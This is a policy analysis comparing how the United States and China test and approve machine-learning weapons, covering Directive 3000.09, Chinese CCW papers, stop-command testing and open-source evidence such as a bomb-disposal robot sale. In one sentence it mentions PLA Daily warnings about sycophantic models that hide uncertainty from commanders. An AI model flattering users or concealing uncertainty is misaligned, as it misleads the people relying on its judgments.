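| Display | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted | Correct decisions |
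|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 76 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 82 |
| Explanation that always sounds convincing | 79 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 80 |
| Explanation that exposes errors | 74 of 80 | 5 of 20 | 89 |

The convincing explanation raises the number of accepted recommendations from 90 to 98 but makes decisions worse. The last display lowers the number to 79 and gives the best results. A survey of operators' trust in the system might well rank the displays in the wrong order.

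Testers would have to plant wrong recommendations in such a trial to have enough to count. Operators who know this will check more carefully than they would in a real operation, where errors are rarer and operators haven't been told to expect any. Hiding a few errors in long, routine exercises would give a more realistic figure but would take far more of the operators' time.

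## How Chinese approaches compare with US assurance of machine-learning weapons

American testers face most of the difficulties that Chinese authors describe, including operators who stop checking. The United States has published far more of its rules for autonomous weapons than China has, so any comparison is lopsided, and on several points Chinese practice is unknown.

### The American directive

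The main US rule is the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which took effect on 25 January 2023 and replaced a 2012 version. In June 2026, President Trump ordered the department, which the administration now calls the Department of War, to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). The deadline was 3 September, but no revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version is still the best guide to the rules.

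Pentagon directives normally come up for review only every ten years, according to a War on the Rocks article by people who worked on the 2023 revision. Annual review suits a fast-changing technology, but a drone that takes three years to develop could face three sets of rules.

The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. A semi-autonomous weapon attacks only targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. AGORA's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an unofficial copy of the full text in a database of AI laws and policies, sets out the main requirements:

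- Senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding. The approvers are the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the under secretary for policy, and the under secretary for research (first approval) or acquisition (second).
- Autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons both need realistic developmental and operational tests, including against an enemy who adapts.
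- If machine learning changes how a weapon operates, testers have to examine it again.
- A substantial change to the algorithms, missions, environments or targets of an approved weapon requires a new senior review.

Semi-autonomous weapons and some supervised defences against incoming attacks are exempt from the senior review. Breaking Defense reported in 2023 that the deputy secretary can also waive the review for urgent military need.

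The directive sets no maximum failure rate. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" but doesn't define them. A defence official told NOTUS that under the directive a human operator had always been in the loop (*The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*). The text doesn't require this, since it allows weapons that select their own targets.

Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous can depend on its operating rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of Altius drones, made by the American company Anduril, which can reportedly carry out a whole mission alone. Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to approve each attack, which would make the drones semi-autonomous in practice and exempt from the senior review. The target recogniser makes the same mistakes whether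 or not there is an operator to catch them.

### The 2025 guidebook

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) is nonbinding guidance for government test teams. It mainly covers developmental tests, which take place while engineers are still building a system. Operational tests come later and show whether ordinary units can use the system in realistic combat conditions.

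The guidebook starts from the premise that no person continuously controls the machine, so the machine itself has to observe, decide and act in a wide range of conditions. This moves much of the responsibility for safety from the user to the designers, developers and testers. The guidebook lists 13 challenges. Scarce or unrealistic data, "black box" components and the difficulty of covering enough situations closely match Chinese complaints. Others are vague requirements, changing missions, systems that keep learning, and immature measures of how well people and machines work together. The rest concern staff, infrastructure, security vulnerabilities, safety, ethics and links with other systems.

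A matrix shows which methods address which challenge. Many of the methods have close Chinese counterparts:

| US method | What testers or developers do | Nearest Chinese counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Assurance case | Link each claim about the system to evidence | Safety case in T/CICC 35018 |
| Live, virtual and constructive testing | Combine real equipment with simulators and simulated forces | Similar platforms, and parallel testing |
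| Runtime assurance | Monitor the system and switch to a safe action if it breaks a limit | Runtime monitor in T/CICC 35018 |
| Boundary testing | Search for conditions where success turns into failure | Scenario searches for driverless cars |
| Cognitive instrumentation | Record what the software perceived and why it acted | Observability in T/CICC 35019 |
| Task-based certification | Approve the system for one task at a time | Proposals to license aviation software like pilots |
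| Post-acceptance testing | Keep testing after delivery | In-service assessment |

Task-based certification is among the more useful approaches for learned components. Suppose a drone finds ships reliably at sea but often misses lorries in woods. A certifier using an average score might reject it for both tasks or, worse, approve it for both. Approval by task would let a navy use the drone while an army waited for a better version.

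Some of the resemblance comes from borrowing. Chinese work on autonomy grades grew out of the American ALFUS framework, and Chinese specialists have studied US operational testing of space equipment. But most of the counterparts in the table are voluntary standards or research proposals, and the US guidebook is also only advice. The similarity therefore shows that specialists in both countries know much the same methods, but not that either military applies them to every weapon.

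### A smaller test office and a faster timetable

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation oversees operational tests and reports on them to the defence secretary and Congress. The director can't veto a weapon, but by law a major programme can't go into full production until Congress has received the director's report. A Pentagon manual of December 2024, DoDM 5000.101, deals specifically with operational and live-fire testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems.

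In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the test office cut to 46 people, about half its previous size, and ended its contractor support. The 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). The staff cuts left the duty to test in place, but fewer people can now object to a weak test plan. For example, a programme office might now run only 60 trials of a target recogniser where the test office would once have insisted on 300, although there is no public count of how often the smaller office has approved such a plan.

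Meanwhile, pressure on the US military to adopt AI has grown. In January 2026, Hegseth called for an "AI-first" force. In June, the Department of War memo *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026) created a single manager for unmanned systems. The Senate Appropriations Committee also complains of slow acquisition and recommends extra money for drones in its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*.

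The most ambitious plan is for an Autonomous Warfare Command, which is due to begin initial operations by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that a memo of 30 November sets dates for naming a commander, creating robotics careers and discussing legal powers with Congress. None of the milestones Vincent reports concerns testing, but the memo is only one page long and other documents may cover it.

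NSPM-11 calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", but also for rigorous testing, an AI test range if Congress funds one, and standard test methods within 120 days. The methods may remain unpublished. The testing rules therefore still exist, though critics sometimes imply that the 2026 changes abolished them. Under those changes, however, a weakened oversight system must handle more weapons in less time.

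By contrast, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft defence bill, completed in June, would strengthen testing and review. It would write the directive's review process into law, set test criteria and create a repository of failures and near misses. It would also make the shrunken test office responsible for ensuring that autonomous weapons work against adaptive enemies, so the bill's value would depend heavily on the office's staff and money.

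### Point by point

| Point | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block fielding | Senior reviewers for non-exempt autonomous weapons; acquisition officials for others | The authority for fielding approval; who this is for a given weapon is often not known |
| Independence of testers | Separate service test agencies, with a central office overseeing them | Military bodies separate from the maker; independence from the buyer not known |
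| Published rules | Directive, manual and guidebook | Summaries of regulations and some GJB standards |
| Published results | Findings on some programmes, but not the senior reviews | Very few |
| Updates | New tests, and a new senior review for substantial changes | Usually a targeted configuration qualification |
| Continued learning | New tests if learning changes how the weapon operates | Not known |
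| Simulation | Recommended alongside live tests | Recommended by CICC; military requirement not known |
| Runtime monitoring | Recommended by the guidebook | Recommended by CICC; military requirement not known |
| Legal review | Required by the directive | A treaty duty; procedure for AI weapons not known |
| Operational experience | Recent use of AI in combat operations | No major war since 1979 |

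Neither country leaves the decision to the manufacturer. The US reviewers come from outside the programme office, which should help, but they serve a leadership that is pressing for faster adoption. In China, the military purchasing side organises the operational test, and it has good reason both to want a weapon that works and to stay on schedule. It is not known whether a PLA tester can overrule a buyer in a hurry, or whether either country's reviewers have ever rejected a weapon because of its learned component.

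The clearest difference between the written rules concerns updates. If developers retrained a drone's recogniser so that the drone could attack a new class of vehicle, testers would have to examine it again under the US directive. If the drone is an autonomous weapon, the new target set would probably also trigger another senior review. Under China's configuration standard, a targeted qualification would normally be enough, so the drone might not undergo another operational test. Both rules are open to interpretation because a US programme manager can call a change insubstantial and a Chinese manager can define narrowly what must be qualified.

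NSPM-11 also requires the government to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system without federal knowledge and approval. This would help testers, who need to know that the model in service is the one they tested. China's GJB 5235A requires approval of software changes too.

Published Chinese and US advice on simulation and runtime monitoring is so similar that it gives little reason to expect one side to get better results than the other. Practice may differ a great deal, because a US team may be able to check its simulator against recordings from recent operations.

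China has a firmer treaty duty than the United States to review the legality of new weapons, though the US procedure is more visible. China is a party to Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, and Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful. The United States hasn't ratified the protocol, but its directive requires a legal review, and the waiver for urgent need doesn't remove that requirement.

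American combat experience is valuable, but much of it involves software that helps people find targets rather than autonomous weapons. Just Security found no reports in July 2026 of the US military using offensive fully autonomous weapons. NOTUS reported that AI helped identify targets in the war in Iran, and that US forces mistakenly struck a girls' school there, reportedly because outdated data labelled it a military site. It is unclear whether AI contributed to the mistake. But a weapon test would not have exposed the error, because even a perfect target-recognition system would have found the building it was assigned.

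The guidebook excludes decision aids that don't act physically, and the directive focuses on weapons. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should treat the software that connects detection, decision and attack as a weapon system in its own right. In ChinaTalk's *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*, Michael Horowitz, who oversaw the office that rewrote the directive, discusses the related danger of generals trusting their dashboards too much. *PLA Daily*'s warnings about sycophantic models and hidden uncertainty concern much the same problem.

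### Does China care less about assurance?

People in Washington often claim that China will field unsafe systems because it cares less about assurance. NSPM-11 comes close to this claim when it accuses unnamed competitors of using AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", but it offers no evidence.

The Chinese record suggests that the PLA cares about assurance. CSET found dozens of Chinese articles on obstacles to military AI, CICC has issued a set of detailed standards, and the PLA's normal process includes two formal decisions before a system enters full service. Papers and voluntary standards are weak evidence of what the PLA does in practice, but an institution that didn't care would have little reason to produce so much technical work on the subject.

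The better reasons to worry about Chinese testing could lead even a conscientious military to field a dangerous drone. Officers may hide failures out of fear. No outside body publishes test results that would embarrass a manufacturer, and the PLA has no recent war from which to learn which tests were unrealistic.

The claim would be stronger if records showed that the PLA had fielded learning-enabled weapons after they failed their requirements, while holding conventional weapons to the usual standard. Without the comparison with conventional weapons, the records might only show general haste. The claim would be weaker if there were evidence that the PLA had delayed or rejected a weapon because of its neural network, a contract with a firm limit on failures, or a GJB standard with binding rules for retraining.

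Accident counts could mislead a comparison because the two militaries may disclose different shares of their accidents. Suppose US drones have 10 serious accidents in 10,000 flights and the military discloses 8, while Chinese drones have 20 in the same number of flights and the PLA discloses 2. To outsiders, the Chinese accident rate would look a quarter as high as the American rate, when it was actually twice as high.

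### Do US rules guarantee better assurance?

The opposite claim, that US rules guarantee better assurance, has a reasonable basis. The directive is public and binding on the department, it requires new tests when learning changes a weapon's behaviour, and members of Congress can press the department on it. No public evidence shows that China has an equivalent for learned components.

The US senior review is far from a guarantee, because as of 2019 its ability to stop a bad weapon was untested. Seven years after the first directive, no weapon had been required to go through the review, according to Breaking Defense. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that needed it, or perhaps programme managers kept an operator in the loop partly to avoid it. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2023 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2023) credited the Pentagon with taking the policy seriously but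 called the revised directive an inadequate response to the legal, ethical and security risks.

Outsiders can't check what has happened since. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reported that Pentagon officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons they had reviewed. The Pentagon was still disclosing little nearly three years later, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). Some secrecy is reasonable, since a list of a weapon's failures would help an enemy. But the Pentagon could publish the number of reviews, rejections and waivers without describing any weapon.

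Horowitz told NOTUS that he was not especially worried about the coming revision because he trusts the military to prioritise reliability in the weapons it deploys. That is plausible, as commanders don't want drones that attack their own troops. But Chinese commanders have the same incentive, so it gives the US military little advantage over the PLA.

The US rules probably make good assurance more likely, provided that enough independent people remain to apply them. The case for this would be stronger if developers had to fix a learned component before fielding because of test reports, and weaker if waivers were routine or reviews approved every weapon.

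Congress may get some of this evidence even if the public doesn't. A legislative provision that AGORA summarises would require the defence secretary to report any waiver of the directive to the congressional defence committees within 30 days, with the reasons and expected duration. If the Autonomous Warfare Command meets its October 2027 deadline, the number of waivers granted for its first weapons would be a good indication of how much the rules still constrain the Pentagon.

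## Testing and reliability in China's diplomatic papers

The PLA publishes few rules for testing learned components, but Chinese diplomats have been writing about autonomous weapons since at least 2016. They submitted several papers to talks in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The papers are policy statements for other governments and contain no instructions for PLA test bases.

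### What China has written about testing

The most direct statement on testing is in *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security* (2025), a submission to the UN by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs. It proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels". Under such a system, a drone that maps minefields might need less testing than one that suggests targets, and much less than one that attacks them. The submission doesn't define the levels or specify who would do the testing.

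| Date | Paper | Testing and reliability | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2021 | Position paper on military AI | Better reliability, more capacity to assess AI security, no premature use | People can suspend a weapon at any time |
| August 2022 | Working paper on autonomous weapons | More specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution | Acceptable weapons always stay under control |
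| April 2025 | Submission on military AI | Testing based on risk levels | People bear final responsibility |
| November 2025 | Arms control white paper | A "quality control system" | Control prevents unauthorised actions |
| November 2025 | Working paper for CCW members | Nothing specific | General principles only |

The 2021 entry comes from the *Position Paper of the People’s Republic of China on Regulating Military Applications* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2021), which also calls for operator training and human interaction with a weapon throughout its life. The white paper, *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (State Council Information Office, 2025), refers to the "necessity to establish" quality control. This may mean that a quality control system didn't yet exist, or it may only be a general principle.

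In the last paper in the table, China (2025) suggested that states exchange information on policy and law enforcement. No newer Chinese paper on these weapons appears to be public, although the convention held a review conference in November 2026.

None of these papers contains a failure rate, a number of trials or a deadline. China's government can be much more specific when it wants manufacturers to comply, as in its rules for driverless cars.

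### Acceptable and unacceptable weapons

China's *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating "acceptable" ones. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

1. It carries enough explosive, or some other means, to kill.
2. No person intervenes in or controls any part of its task.
3. Nobody can stop it once it has started.
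4. It kills and maims regardless of conditions, situations and targets.
5. It learns by itself from its surroundings and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

Under China's definition, an acceptable weapon may be highly autonomous but must always stay under human control. It must be secure, reliable and manageable, and people must be able to suspend it at any time. It must also comply with the law of armed conflict, including the duties to distinguish military targets from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take precautions.

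The proposed ban covers only weapons with all five characteristics. A simple landmine falls outside it because it doesn't learn, even though it kills, needs no operator, can't be called off and explodes under anyone who steps on it. China says the list is "not limited to" these five, so negotiators could add to it. But if a weapon still had to have every characteristic on the list, each addition would narrow the ban.

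A weapon that falls outside the ban isn't necessarily acceptable. A lethal weapon can have or lack each of the other four characteristics, which gives 16 combinations. One is unacceptable, and at most two fit the description of acceptable weapons, which doesn't mention learning. The other 13 or more belong to neither class, although some hardly make sense, such as a weapon beyond all human control that a person can still stop. China didn't explain how states should treat weapons that belong to neither class.

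Requiring several characteristics together makes sense because most of them also describe ordinary weapons. An artillery shell, for instance, can't be recalled. But a ban can exclude ordinary weapons with fewer than five conditions. In 2022, seven European countries proposed outlawing lethal systems that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, according to the *CCW Report* from Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks. A drone that hunted for targets alone for a week, recognised them well and never learned might fall under the European ban, but it clearly wouldn't fall under the Chinese one.

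China's proposed ban would also add little to existing law, which already forbids indiscriminate attacks. No sensible commander would want a weapon with all five characteristics, because it could attack its own side and nobody could stop it.

### What a tester would have to show

The two classes have different standards for stopping a weapon. One successful stop shows that a weapon can be terminated, which takes it out of the unacceptable class. To be acceptable, it must stop whenever someone tells it to, and no number of trials can fully prove that. If a drone obeys all 300 stop commands in a test, its testers can rule out failure rates above about 1%, but only for the conditions they tried.

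Those conditions should include jamming, long delays and the last seconds of an attack. With a two-second communication delay, the longest that CICC's swarm test standard covers, a drone diving at 50 metres per second travels 100 metres before a stop command arrives. Testers could report the last moment at which the command still works, which would be more honest than claiming that it works "at any time". Swarms need a separate test because, if each of 50 drones independently has a 99% chance of stopping on command, the chance that all of them stop is only about 61%.

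A drone that loses its link can't receive a stop command. It could abandon any attack automatically, but then an enemy could stop the attack by jamming the link. CICC's architecture standard for unmanned systems recommends that a disconnected vehicle be able to continue preset tasks. If the preset task is an attack, the drone follows the standard but no longer meets the diplomats' condition, a conflict that neither text resolves.

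A weapon can just as easily avoid having the fourth characteristic, killing regardless of target. Suppose a drone watches a road used by 900 civilian lorries and 100 military ones, and classifies 90% of each kind correctly. If it attacks everything it classifies as military, it hits 90 military lorries and 90 civilian ones. That would be a terrible result, but the drone does distinguish between targets, so it isn't "unacceptable" as China defines the term.

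China's paper doesn't set a limit on such errors, and testers would need one to show that a weapon is acceptable. They would also need harder test cases than lorries. The law protects soldiers who are surrendering or badly wounded, so the tests should include a soldier with raised hands as well as a farmer with a shovel. Even if the weapon recognised everything correctly, testers still couldn't tell from that whether an attack was proportionate, because that depends on the value of the target and on who is nearby.

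Evolution is the hardest characteristic to test because it depends on what people expected, so testers would have to write those expectations down first. For a search drone, they might specify that it follows only road vehicles and stays above 100 metres. They could then run 1,000 fixed scenarios, let the drone fly and learn for a month, and run the same scenarios again. If the drone follows boats in the second run, it has exceeded the written expectations. But a developer could avoid this result by writing an expectation as vague as "the drone may improve its tactics".

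A drone with fixed weights can't evolve in this sense, but it can still behave unexpectedly in unfamiliar conditions. The fifth characteristic therefore covers continued learning but leaves out most of the unexpected behavior that worries testers of fixed networks.

China encouraged more specific criteria for evaluating autonomy and evolution, but its 2025 papers don't supply any. This encouragement suggests that its diplomats knew both terms were too loose.

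The 2022 paper also states that autonomy raises no humanitarian concern outside the "killing chain", and gives reconnaissance drones as an example. This claim is too broad, because an unarmed drone's error can still kill civilians, for example if it reports a bus as a missile launcher and a crew fires on its report.

### Summits and statements with the United States

The main international summits on military AI took place in The Hague in 2023, Seoul in 2024 and A Coruña in 2026. China endorsed the call to action in The Hague. It attended the Seoul summit but didn't endorse the more detailed "blueprint", and neither China nor the United States endorsed the 2026 declaration. None of the three texts was binding, so China committed itself to little by endorsing the first, and its later refusals don't show that it rejected human control.

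According to CCTV News, Xi and President Biden affirmed in Lima in November 2024 that people should keep control of decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently and responsibly. The first statement is clear but covers only nuclear weapons. An autonomous drone with a conventional warhead falls under the second, which sets no measurable standard.

At the White House summit in September 2026, Xi called for AI to stay under human control, while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). The two leaders agreed to set up a channel for AI safety (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). Such a channel could help after an accident, but it doesn't require anyone to test a weapon beforehand.

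They met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that both sides agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) also quotes a broader version, in which humans take part in any military decision that AI makes. If a general approves a week-long operation in which drones choose 400 targets by themselves, the operation meets the first version but not the second, because no human took part in choosing the targets.

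Voice of America reported in November 2026 that this agreement appeared in no written statement released after the talks. China's account was more general. It said that the two countries should keep AI "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, noted that neither side had explained how the agreement would work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reported that the two governments agreed to draw up an action plan for "strategic stability", and the agreement on AI may yet appear there. For now, Bessent's two sentences are the fullest public version, and they lack the detail a tester would need to design a trial.

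### Concern for control, or freedom for China

The papers may reflect a genuine fear in China of losing control of its weapons. Its military repeats the diplomats' position. Defence ministry spokesman Wu Qian said that weapons must always remain under human control, according to Geopolitechs' *China's National Defense Ministry pledges to regulate military use of AI*. *PLA Daily* has published similar arguments for Chinese officers, who aren't the audience for a UN paper. The Lima statement also limits China's own nuclear forces, at least in principle.

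Chinese delegates defend the five characteristics too. The analysis *China's position on autonomous weapons* finds that these characteristics set an extremely high threshold for regulation. But the delegates interviewed for it didn't consider the definition narrow, because they thought weapons with no human oversight could soon exist, especially in technologically advanced countries such as the United States. The delegates have an obvious reason to defend their own text, but their fear is plausible.

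The other reading is that China drafts its papers to constrain others while leaving itself free. In 2016 it supported a binding protocol on the use of autonomous weapons. Its April 2018 paper, which introduced the five characteristics, dropped that support, according to Lawfare, which saw "strategic ambiguity" in the change. A few days later, on 13 April, the Chinese delegation called for a ban, but only on use, so states could still have developed and built the weapons. CNAS's *China's Strategic Ambiguity and Shifting Approach to Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2018) points out that the Chinese air force released details of a contest for fully autonomous drone swarms on the same day. Despite the awkward timing, the two announcements don't contradict each other, because a swarm that stops on command would have been legal under the proposed ban.

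In the later papers, China also asks more of its rivals than of itself. In the 2021 paper, it urges major countries not to seek "absolute military advantage", which it often accuses the United States of doing. The 2022 paper lets each country choose its own measures for acceptable weapons. The Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, concludes in *Behind Beijng's proposal to regulate military applications of AI* that Beijing wanted to present itself as a responsible player.

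Both readings are probably right, since a government can worry about uncontrollable weapons and still prefer rules that don't constrain it. The 2022 paper returned to the idea of a treaty, modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers, so China hasn't simply backed away from one since 2016. But the treaty it described would prohibit almost nothing the PLA is likely to want.

Other countries besides China are also keeping their options open. Countries at the November 2026 review conference agreed to more talks but did not decide whether any future measures would be binding. CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) attributes the weak result to opposition from big arms producers such as the United States and Russia.

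### No offer of inspection

None of these papers offers inspection of AI weapons, a shared test method or disclosure of test results. The 2022 paper comes closest, as China supports exchanges there through case studies, scenario workshops and the sharing of practice. Workshops could be useful if engineers discussed real failures, but diplomats could also hold them without discussing any Chinese weapons.

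By the end of 2024, China had received 701 on-site inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, 508 of them at civilian industrial sites, according to a white paper from its State Council Information Office. On nuclear weapons, China argues in the same paper that openness about intentions and policies matters most and that each country should decide on its own measures. Its papers on military AI are much closer to this nuclear position than to its acceptance of chemical weapons inspections.

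Inspecting AI weapons would be harder than inspecting a chemical plant. Even if an inspector watched a drone obey 300 stop commands, its owner could install different software the next day. Inspectors would need a way to check which version was in service, but few militaries would let a rival examine their code.

Sharing test methods would reveal much less. China could publish a procedure for testing stop commands under jamming, specifying the number of trials and the delays to use, and try it with other countries on a civil drone. That wouldn't prove anything about the PLA's own drones, but it would give "human suspension at any time" a testable meaning.

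## What open sources can and cannot show about certification

Without inspections or shared test results, outsiders have to judge Chinese certification from public documents and pictures. A full record of one approval would identify the system and its software version, the unit that tested it, the criteria, the results and the body that approved it. The closest thing to such a record comes from a company that sells bomb-disposal robots to the Chinese military, but it contains only part of this information and doesn't show that the robots use AI.

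The PLA's official 2011 dictionary defines an "AI weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. Kania (2020), in *“AI Weapons” in Chinese Military Innovation*, found no direct evidence that the PLA had formally fielded a weapon that fully met this definition. The PLA had then published nothing about how it tested such systems. Since then, summaries of the 2022 regulation and some GJB standards have become public, so outsiders know more about the procedure but little more about its results. In October 2025 Nouwens still considered it impossible to measure how far the PLA had integrated AI into its forces, because reliable information was too patchy.

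### What each kind of evidence can support

The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how much they can show about formal approval, strongest first. The order would be different for other questions. For example, journal articles come last here but are the best source on what worries Chinese testers.

| Evidence | What it can support | Usual wrong inference |
|---|---|---|
| Company filings on military sales | The military inspected and bought a product | Inspection at delivery is the same as fielding approval |
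| Procurement notices and contract awards | The PLA wanted something, or chose a supplier | The product exists and works |
| Foreign intelligence and government reports | A government believes that a system is in service | A system in service has passed every test |
| Test-base publications | Test staff are working on a problem | Their method is the base's official procedure |
| State media | Soldiers have tried a system | A vehicle with no crew aboard drives itself |
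| Exhibitions and parades | Someone has built at least a display model | A displayed weapon is an approved one |
| Titles of closed standards | A military document on the subject exists | The title reveals what the document requires |
| Group standards | Several organisations agreed on a text | The PLA requires it |
| Patents | An applicant wants to protect an idea | The idea works in a real product |
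| Journal articles | Researchers proposed or tried a method | The PLA uses it |

Reuters ran into several of these limits in 2025 when it reviewed hundreds of Chinese papers, patents and procurement records. Calcalist's *China's next-generation weapons*, which carries the full story, reports that two dozen of the tenders and patents concerned drones that recognise and track targets or fly in formation with little human help, but Reuters couldn't establish whether all the products had been built. In November 2024 the PLA invited bids for robot dogs that would scout in packs and clear explosives, but Reuters couldn't find out whether anyone had supplied them.

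A research result can look like a test result. In one claim in the review, Xi'an Technological University said its DeepSeek-based system had assessed 10,000 battlefield scenarios in 48 seconds, a job that would take human planners 48 hours. Reuters could not verify this. Even if the claim is true, it shows how fast the system is, not whether its assessments were correct.

In a newer review of more than 80 papers and patents, Reuters found that Chinese military researchers had trained domestic models on the outputs of American models from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). This is good evidence of how some researchers work, but it does not show that any fielded Chinese weapon contains such a model.

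The title of a closed standard mainly shows that the PLA has addressed a subject. A hypothetical GJB standard called "Test methods for target recognition software" could set a minimum detection rate, or it could only specify the format of the test report. The prefix helps a little, since GJB/Z marks a guidance document. Analysts can easily give group standards too much weight because anyone can read them.

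Procurement notices are stronger evidence because they show that a buyer was prepared to spend money, but they still describe only what the buyer wants. In November 2026 two committees of the US House of Representatives cited a notice of 10 July in which the PLA specified DeepSeek for a cyber training range and requested "intelligent attack" functions. The committees did not identify a live operation in which the PLA had used the model, according to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026). A contract award is better evidence than a notice because it names the winner. CSET found that state-owned firms such as CETC and Norinco won the most AI-related contracts. But a firm can win a development contract and then deliver a system that fails its tests.

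Pictures are the easiest evidence to misread. Chinese military television once showed a converted Type 59 that it called the PLA's first unmanned tank. Shephard Media's *China explores unmanned tank technology* describes a soldier in the footage driving the tank from nearby, using a console with a steering wheel. Viewers could tell that the tank wasn't autonomous only because the soldier was in the shot. In Desmarais's *‘AI is the key to global power status’*, Sam Bresnick, who wrote the CSET study of Chinese experts' worries, similarly notes that someone outside the picture may be controlling the robot dogs in newer videos. He also asks what state television meant when it called the drones in the 2025 Victory Day parade AI-enabled, since they might use AI to choose targets or only to navigate.

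Makers' descriptions leave the same question open. A 2022 profile by Kang Xi in *China Securities Journal* lists "fully autonomous" control modes among the features of the Wing Loong, an armed drone that China exports. This could mean anything from an automatic landing to an unsupervised attack. The profile also says that a new version met its payload and endurance targets on its first flight, but neither target concerns autonomy. At the 2024 Zhuhai air show, a Norinco video presented a system that sent out drones, tracked targets and planned strikes, leaving only the order to fire to people. Defense One's *New products show China’s quest to automate battle* reports that the PLA had tried the system in an exercise. This is more than a display but not a formal test, and the public account includes no results.

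Export sales can also mislead. RUSI describes a robot dog with four anti-tank missiles that a state-linked Chinese firm presented in Riyadh as ready for production. The firm built it for export, so the PLA may never have tested it. China licenses arms exports, but a licence to sell a weapon abroad doesn't mean that the weapon met a PLA requirement.

Foreign government reports are worth taking seriously mainly because they may draw on secret sources, but readers can't check those sources. Two Taiwanese officers, Lin Youlang and Lin Zhaonan, wrote in *淺析中共地面無人戰鬥車發展對我防衛作戰之啟示* that by 2022 China had fielded 88 Sharp Claw and 120 Mule-200 unmanned ground vehicles with its troops in Tibet. Even if these figures are correct, they don't show what kind of approval the vehicles had, which may have covered only restricted or trial fielding.

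### A robot with a paper trail

Beijing Jingpin (晶品特装), a company listed in Shanghai, makes a bomb-disposal robot called the R901. In 2024 the stock exchange questioned the company about a fall in its profits, and Jingpin replied (2024) with an unusually detailed account of how a military robot reaches its buyer. It identified the buyer only as "Customer 44", a military body.

On 13 September 2023 Customer 44 told Jingpin to prepare a batch of R901s. The contract, worth 40.8 million yuan, followed on 25 December, and Jingpin recorded the revenue before the end of the month. The company's rules allow this only after its inspectors have passed the robots and the customer's representative has accepted them. The representative then issues a certificate that the goods passed military inspection. Jingpin also sold the customer a second model, the multipurpose R903, for 4.2 million yuan in the same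 quarter.

The certificate shows that someone on the military side examined the goods. But it covers acceptance at delivery, when an inspector checks that a batch matches what the buyer ordered. It doesn't show that the design passed the performance and operational tests that lead to approval. It also doesn't show that soldiers have the robots, because Jingpin records the sale once the accepted goods are in a designated storage area on its own premises.

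Jingpin's annual report summary (2026) describes some of the earlier steps in general terms. For direct sales to the military, the company builds a prototype and the customer tests it against rival bidders' prototypes. The customer also considers price and the firm's record, and the winner normally gets the later batches too. When Jingpin supplies a part of somebody else's system, its work has to pass several reviews, including one for configuration qualification. The summary doesn't connect any of these steps to a named robot.

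| Step | What is public about the R901 | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Research and design | Jingpin says it develops most of its technology itself | Inferred |
| Trial against rival prototypes | This is Jingpin's usual route to a military order | Inferred |
| Performance test and configuration qualification | No date, test unit, criteria or result | Unknown |
| Operational test and fielding approval | No date, test unit, criteria or result | Unknown |
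| Order | Notice and contract, with dates and price | Documented |
| Acceptance | Military inspection before the sale counted as revenue | Documented |
| Use by troops | Repeated orders make it likely, but no unit is named | Inferred |
| In-service assessment | Nothing | Unknown |
| Any learned component | Nothing | Unknown |

The military bought R901s in both 2022 and 2023, so the design had probably received some form of approval. The purchases don't prove it, though, because production can start before the approvals are complete.

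Dates can also mislead. Jingpin's robots passed inspection within a week of the contract, so work on them probably began earlier. In 2022 the customer's acceptance of a much larger batch, worth 128 million yuan in revenue, slipped from the second quarter to the third. Jingpin attributes the delay to the customer without explaining further, so the cause could have been a failed test or, just as easily, paperwork.

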